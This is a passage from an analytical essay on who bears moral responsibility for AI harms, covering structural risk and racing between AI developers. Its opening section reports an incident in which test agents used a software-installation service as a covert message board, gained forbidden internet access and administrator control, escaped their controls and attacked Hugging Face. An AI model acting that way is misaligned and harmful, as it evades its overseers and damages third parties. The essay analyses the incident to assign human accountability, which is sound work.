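OpenAI made the choices that gave the agents the opportunity to act as they did. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company ran the tests without some of the safeguards on its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. It also gave the agents access to a shared service for installing software, which they used to exchange messages and reach the internet.

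OpenAI's staff had several opportunities to prevent the harm. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, after an alert, responders traced suspicious network activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service, and OpenAI took it offline. After repairs, the tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

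Under guaranteed prevention, anyone with the authority to keep the tests off is responsible, because agents that aren't running can't attack anyone. Stopping the tests was also the safest option under avoidance potential. The remaining question is whether it was reasonable to expect the staff to stop them.

They have two possible excuses. The agents escaped in July through a software flaw that nobody had known about, and OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. The first excuse is fairly weak. Agents had already got past the controls in May and June, so people could have foreseen another escape without knowing the exact flaw.

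The second excuse is better, at least for the leaders. If no one had put the facts together, this could be the kind of case Pettit's view depends on. But the responders on 27 June had already connected the message board, the network activity and the test, so some people apparently did have the main facts. It is harder to judge from outside whether they could have known how serious the danger was.

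The agents' conduct doesn't re-establish a responsibility void. OpenAI quotes reasoning in which some agents described the attack as unethical and declined to join it. If AI agents can be moral agents, those that took part seem to have had an alternative and may be responsible. If they can't, the question is again whether the people who ran the test are responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem doesn't clearly apply either, since it requires a loop that includes people, and during the attack the agents mainly responded to one another.

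OpenAI accepted a good deal of responsibility as an organisation. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company writes that the attack involved actions "that no human directed", but also that "this incident should never have occurred". It admits that it had not extended its strongest safeguards to all its internal tests, that weak escalation of early warnings contributed to the incident, and that some of those warnings should have led to an earlier response. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

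So responsibility returned to an organisation, although this doesn't settle which individuals share it. OpenAI's account names no one who advised against stopping the test or approved its resumption. Thompson criticised the report on the September 11 attacks for a similar omission. METR could not fill this gap, because its inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. Most of the evidence about what the staff knew therefore comes from OpenAI. This leaves outsiders with the problem of many hands. A responsibility void is possible only if everyone who could have stopped the tests had a good excuse, and the decision of 27 June makes that doubtful.

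OpenAI has since begun to set clearer rules about which teams must respond to an alert and who can stop or restart a test. After the most severe alerts, the responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This gives identifiable people the power to prevent harm, provided that 30 minutes is soon enough. But OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be fully autonomous for severe problems. A program would then decide whether to stop the activity, and if it failed to act, the people to question would be those who designed and approved it.

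## Whether "no culpable actor" makes sense for structural AI risk

The intrusion at Hugging Face began with one company's tests. Other dangers from AI could arise between organisations, for example if several developers cut back on safety because their rivals have. Writers on AI policy call these structural risks, meaning risks that arise from how a technology changes the incentives and circumstances of many actors, rather than from one actor's misuse or accident. Some descriptions suggest that such a risk has "no culpable actor". If that is right, the harm is blameless, not just a responsibility void.

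### What the sources claim

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, introduced the idea of structural AI risk. They thought that discussions of AI focused on malicious users and faulty systems, and therefore on the last step before a harm. Their historical example is the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it enabled states to track one another's hidden missiles and submarines, even a state that wanted only to defend itself might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis.

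Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that in many situations, the level of risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

The agents may still be culpable. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that the pressure can affect even well-intentioned and competent people, but they don't claim that everyone who gives in to it fits that description. In one of their examples, a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018 after detecting the person in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had made the dangerous choice to turn the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The pressure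 helps explain their decision, but it does little to reduce their responsibility for it.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI by asking questions about the people who created the technology, starting with whether a unified group, such as a company, is primarily accountable for the technology. If not, it calls the harm "diffusion of responsibility". Its real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, before people reversed the damage. In a fictional example, companies automate until they can trade among themselves without serving human needs. Firms that insist on keeping human workers can't compete, and company boards lose track of what their own firms are doing.

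Critch and Russell write that no one is "uniquely accountable" or "primarily responsible" in such cases, so many people could still be partly responsible. If the creators are not a unified group, Critch and Russell don't ask whether they expected harm, so only a unified group can fall into the separate category of "willful indifference". If twenty unconnected companies together caused a harm that all of them had foreseen and ignored, it would still count as diffusion of responsibility, so that category can't imply that the companies did nothing wrong. Critch and Russell also compare diffusion of responsibility to the tragedy of the commons, in which Braham and van Hees hold responsible every herder who contributed and had a reasonable alternative.

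They come closer to claiming that no one is culpable when they describe a harmful path that perhaps no individual company is responsible for preventing, or even able to notice. But that claim holds only until someone notices the path.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in each. This could happen without any AI system scheming for power, because companies, governments and individuals would each have reasons to rely more on AI, and those who did would displace those who resisted. Yet some of the people in this account know what they are doing. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation for the sake of future profits, and they cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence policy and culture.

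*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. This assumption also affects who seems responsible, because it leaves out people's decisions to fund, build and release AI, which progress depends on.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the definition closest to "no culpable actor". It defines structural risks as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing only one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. A diagram in the paper gives a shorter version, in which "no single agent is at fault". The two versions aren't equivalent, because the first concerns what would have prevented the harm rather than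 who was at fault. The shorter version is also ambiguous, since it could mean that nobody is at fault or that several agents are.

Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, stated the stronger meaning in a comment on an online post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. To him, "structural" suggests that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". He was describing what the word conveys and did not argue that this is true of any particular harm. Another commenter read the post as being about harms that nobody intends but that result from negligence.

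Other recent works mostly stop short of claiming that no one is culpable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by a single agent, but many people could still have been careless. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) uses the term "structural risks" for the large-scale use of AI agents as imperfect substitutes for people. It does not mention fault, and it calls these risks mostly theoretical so far. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), a system can behave unsafely even if every component follows its rules. But the components are AI agents, and the people who connected them may have been careless.

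The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that harms can be hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is distributed among model developers, application builders, deployers and users. This is the problem of many hands. Despite its title, *No One to Blame* (2026) describes people who deflect blame through disclaimers, terms of service and design choices, and those people may still deserve the blame they avoid.

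### Three things the phrase can mean

"No culpable actor" can mean that no one did wrong, that no single actor's wrongdoing explains the harm, or that blaming actors is not the best way to prevent it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue for something like the last two claims, neither of which implies that everyone is innocent.

For example, when the two factories each dump 20 kg of pollutant, the managers of both do wrong, although neither factory's dumping alone explains the death of the fish.

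Blame can also be a poor remedy for something that is plainly blameworthy. A council may reduce speeding more by narrowing a road than the police do by fining drivers. The drivers who speed are still at fault, and the council can prefer the narrower road without denying this.

Changing a structure also requires particular people to act. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduced new safeguards. Across the risks as a whole, they assigned the most responsibility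 to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

The experts judged who should address the risks, not who deserves blame for them. But someone who neglects a duty to reduce a risk can be at fault if the harm then occurs. Saeri and colleagues' definition of responsibility includes the question of who would allow the harm to happen by failing to act.

### A race between three developers

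A small example separates the claims more precisely. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the others will do. To race is to release a powerful system before making it safe. If any of them races, there is a disaster. (The example is this reference's own illustration, not a model of real companies.)

| Who races | Would a change by one developer have prevented the disaster? | Responsible under avoidance potential and weak dominance | Responsible under guaranteed prevention |
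|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | Yes | A | No one |
| A and B | No | A and B | No one |
| All three | No | All three | No one |

The third column assumes that holding back was an acceptable option. A developer that holds back can never contribute to the disaster, so holding back has an avoidance potential of 1. Racing has an avoidance potential of 0, because a single racer is enough to cause the disaster. Like the two snipers, A can't excuse itself by saying it was certain B would act too. Racing always leads to the disaster, but holding back avoids it if the other two developers also hold back, so holding back weakly dominates racing.

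Under guaranteed prevention, all seven combinations in which at least one developer races are responsibility voids. A developer that holds back can't be sure of preventing the disaster, because another may race. Even a lone racer, which causes the disaster by itself, is therefore not responsible. If the developers chose in turn and saw the earlier choices, the race would have the same structure as Jiang and Naumov's example of three factories with 20 kg each, and a lone racer that chose last would be responsible.

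The second column of the table is close to Google DeepMind's definition of a structural risk. Under this definition, a harm can become structural just because more actors did wrong. If only A races, the disaster isn't structural, because one change would have prevented it. It becomes structural if B races too, even though A has done exactly the same thing.

In the last two rows, no single developer's wrong explains the disaster. Blame may also be a poor remedy, since deterring only A would still leave at least one other developer racing. A rule that stopped all three would work better. But every developer that raced still did wrong if it was reasonable to expect them to hold back.

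### Racing to keep out someone worse

Developers who race may agree that racing is dangerous but argue that a worse competitor would win if they held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued along these lines, saying that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) before authoritarian ones do. AGI here means AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.

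Suppose A believes that racing gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster and holding back gives 15 per cent, because a less careful rival would then lead. These figures are also invented for this reference.

| What A must avoid | Chance if A races | Chance if A holds back | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster caused by A's own system | Up to 10% | 0% | Hold back |
| Any disaster | 10% | 15% | Race |

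If A's duty is to avoid contributing to a disaster through its own system, it should hold back, and it is responsible if it races and its system causes one. If its duty is to make a disaster less likely, it should race, and it would be at fault for holding back.

Braham and van Hees's test can support either answer, depending on how one describes the harm. If the harm is a disaster caused by A's system, holding back has an avoidance potential of 1 and racing has a lower one. If the harm is any disaster at all, holding back can itself count as a contribution, because the rival might not have led without it. Suppose that the circumstances in which racing would end in disaster are entirely different from those in which holding back would. The avoidance potential is then 0.90 for racing and 0.85 for holding back, so racing is the safer choice. (If the same accident could happen whoever led, the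 answer can also depend on whether the game form treats the rival's racing as a choice or as a fixed circumstance.)

Under weak dominance, A is not responsible whichever option it takes, if each option would avoid a disaster in some case where the other would not. A isn't responsible under guaranteed prevention either, because neither option rules out a disaster.

Neither duty is enough alone. A developer that worries only about its own system may avoid blame while the world becomes more dangerous. But if the only duty were to make harm less likely, anyone who could point to someone worse would have an excuse. Andrew Fastow thought the fact that Enron would have found another finance chief did not excuse him. A's defence, if true, is better than the one Fastow rejected, because A claims that its replacement would do more harm, not just the same harm. The strength of A's defence therefore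 depends largely on whether A has good grounds for that estimate.

Now suppose that all three developers race because each believes it is keeping out a less careful rival, and after a disaster each says that it had made the disaster less likely. They can't all be right, because the least careful of the three has no less careful rival. If each thinks it is the most careful, at least two are wrong. The disaster could still be an epistemic void if all of them had excellent grounds for their beliefs. But a developer that knows its rivals consider it less careful than themselves has a reason to doubt its own judgement.

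The belief is also partly self-fulfilling. A thinks holding back is dangerous because the others will race, and they race because they think the same about A. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted if one's opponent is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and argue that one's own conduct can influence whether the opponent races.

Suppose there is a probability q that B and C would also hold back if A did, perhaps because A had proposed an agreement, and that no disaster would happen if all three held back. The chance of disaster if A holds back then falls from 15 per cent to 15 × (1 − q) per cent, which is less than 10 per cent if q is more than 1/3. If A could easily have asked its rivals about an agreement and never did, it has poor grounds for assuming that q is below 1/3.

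Economic models of races can make the outcome look inevitable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Two sides get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do, but a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other does, each side does better by racing, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds the possibility of ruin for everyone. In its model, how bad that ruin would be doesn't affect the point at which a side moves first. The race is a Nash equilibrium, and the sides deploy AGI at a lower threshold than a planner who cared about everyone would choose.

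But even when two sides are in an equilibrium, we may still reasonably expect one of them to change course. Two thieves, for example, may be in an equilibrium when each steals because the other would take anything left behind.

### Could the developers have held back?

The verdicts against the racers depended on the assumption that holding back was an eligible alternative. What happened in 2026 gives some evidence about what we can reasonably expect of AI developers.

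In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This condition resembles A's argument because it implies that pausing is pointless or harmful when a rival is close behind.

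Developers nevertheless held back several times later that year. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and continued with smaller ones. It did so after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities.

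OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters reported the same month, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

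On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also introduced an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. However, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the lost time.

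These decisions show that a leading developer can hold back briefly without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research in August, and said that its September pause hurt it competitively. But such losses do not always excuse a failure to act. A bank teller who would have to risk her life to stop a robbery has a good excuse for not intervening, while a company that would lose a few weeks to a competitor has a much weaker excuse for going ahead, especially if it believes that doing so could lead to a catastrophe.

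Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay either. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a fuller Chinese version of the same article, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. A broker also began recommending the shares that day, and they had joined an MSCI index, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay.

The evidence is much weaker for long pauses. OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, and it paused only after an incident or a worrying test. Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe's earlier argument that competition can determine the large-scale outcome even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while. The pauses of 2026 are consistent with that view. Nobody yet knows what happens to a developer that holds back alone for a year.

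Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had roughly that length of time in mind in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued that developers should slow improvements in AI when safeguards can't keep up. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports his view that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the right path.

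Their agreement weakens the excuse that rivals would certainly race, because each now has some evidence that the others would prefer to slow down. But their public statements don't commit them to doing so. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves and that any successful slowdown would need cooperation between companies and between nations. President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. UA.News adds that competition authorities might treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei himself maintains that only a law can ensure everyone complies.

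So it seems reasonable to expect a leading developer to pause for weeks when it has evidence of danger, but much less clear that we can expect it to stop alone for years. This doesn't excuse a developer that did neither. Braham and van Hees's test requires only that some eligible alternative was safer, and there are many options between racing and stopping. A developer can finish its safety tests, admit outside evaluators, support common rules, or refrain from lobbying against them. It can also follow the rules it wrote for itself, and it would have difficulty arguing that nobody could reasonably expect this. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a system with "High" capability, and further safeguards for a "Critical" one.

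What we can expect of a developer also changes with the evidence. Amodei said that a slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023, because models then could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. By September 2026 he considered the situation "totally different". A developer that raced in 2023 may therefore have an excuse that it would lack if it raced today.

Critics suspect that the calls for restraint are self-interested. UA.News reports the charge that Anthropic wants rules to protect it from competitors. It also reports an editor's view that a slowdown would help the companies financially because each new model costs more than the last. Even if the critics are right about the motives, their argument makes holding back a more eligible option, because it is more reasonable to expect a company to do something that also benefits it.

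### Is the category coherent?

Defenders of the category can say that it picks out harms that need a different kind of prevention. An inquiry that looks only for a wrongdoer may find and punish one without reducing the danger. In the race, replacing the head of A with someone more careful achieves nothing while B and C still race. The same people might behave well under a rule that applied to all three. The defenders' claim is coherent, and it requires no view about who is to blame.

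They can also defend the stronger claim for some cases. Two states that want only to defend themselves might each have good reason to fear an attack and escalate at the same moment, much as the two canoeists steered into each other. Or a group of trading firms might each test its own program carefully but have no way to know how the programs would interact. If the programs together caused a crash that nobody could have foreseen, and nobody had neglected a duty to watch the market as a whole, nobody would be to blame for the losses. The idea of a structural risk with no culpable actor is therefore coherent.

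The case against the category starts with the race between developers, where a harm became structural because a second developer did wrong. If the only test is whether one change would have prevented the harm, we can't distinguish decent people under pressure from a crowd of reckless ones.

The result of the test also depends on how we count the actors. If the three developers merged, a single actor could prevent the disaster, so the risk would no longer be structural. The same is true if a government could forbid all three to race, since one change by that government would be enough. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think regulators, courts and legislatures can often relieve such pressures within a country, and that the biggest practical obstacle is regulators' lack of resources and competence. Between countries, no authority has that power. When a race takes place within one country, the government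 may therefore be culpable if it could have stopped the race and had no good reason not to.

The category also lacks clear boundaries. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that its boundaries would be vague if "structural" meant only that structural causes were especially important. The Uber crash was both an accident and a product of competitive pressure. Shah and colleagues accept such overlaps because they group risks by the kind of remedy each needs.

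The avalanche comparison can also mislead, because snow does not make its own slope steeper, whereas companies that lobby against regulation help create the pressure they later cite as an excuse. Like Miller's caretakers, they may be responsible for the circumstances in which everyone then acts. Anyone who asks why the slope became so steep, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe advise, may find culpable people.

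These objections do little to weaken Zwetsloot and Dafoe's proposal, which they called a structural perspective and meant as a complement to the study of misuse and accidents. A perspective on prevention can have vague boundaries and apply to harms for which people are also to blame. The objections are much more serious if someone uses the word "structural" to clear the people involved of blame. Culpability depends on what each person knew, what they could reasonably have done and how they helped shape the pressures on everyone else.

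If the race between the leading AI developers ended in disaster, it would be especially hard to find them blameless. Several of their heads have publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, so they could not claim to have been unaware of the danger. They would have to rely on the excuse that their rivals would have gone ahead anyway, and explain what they had done to find out whether that was true.
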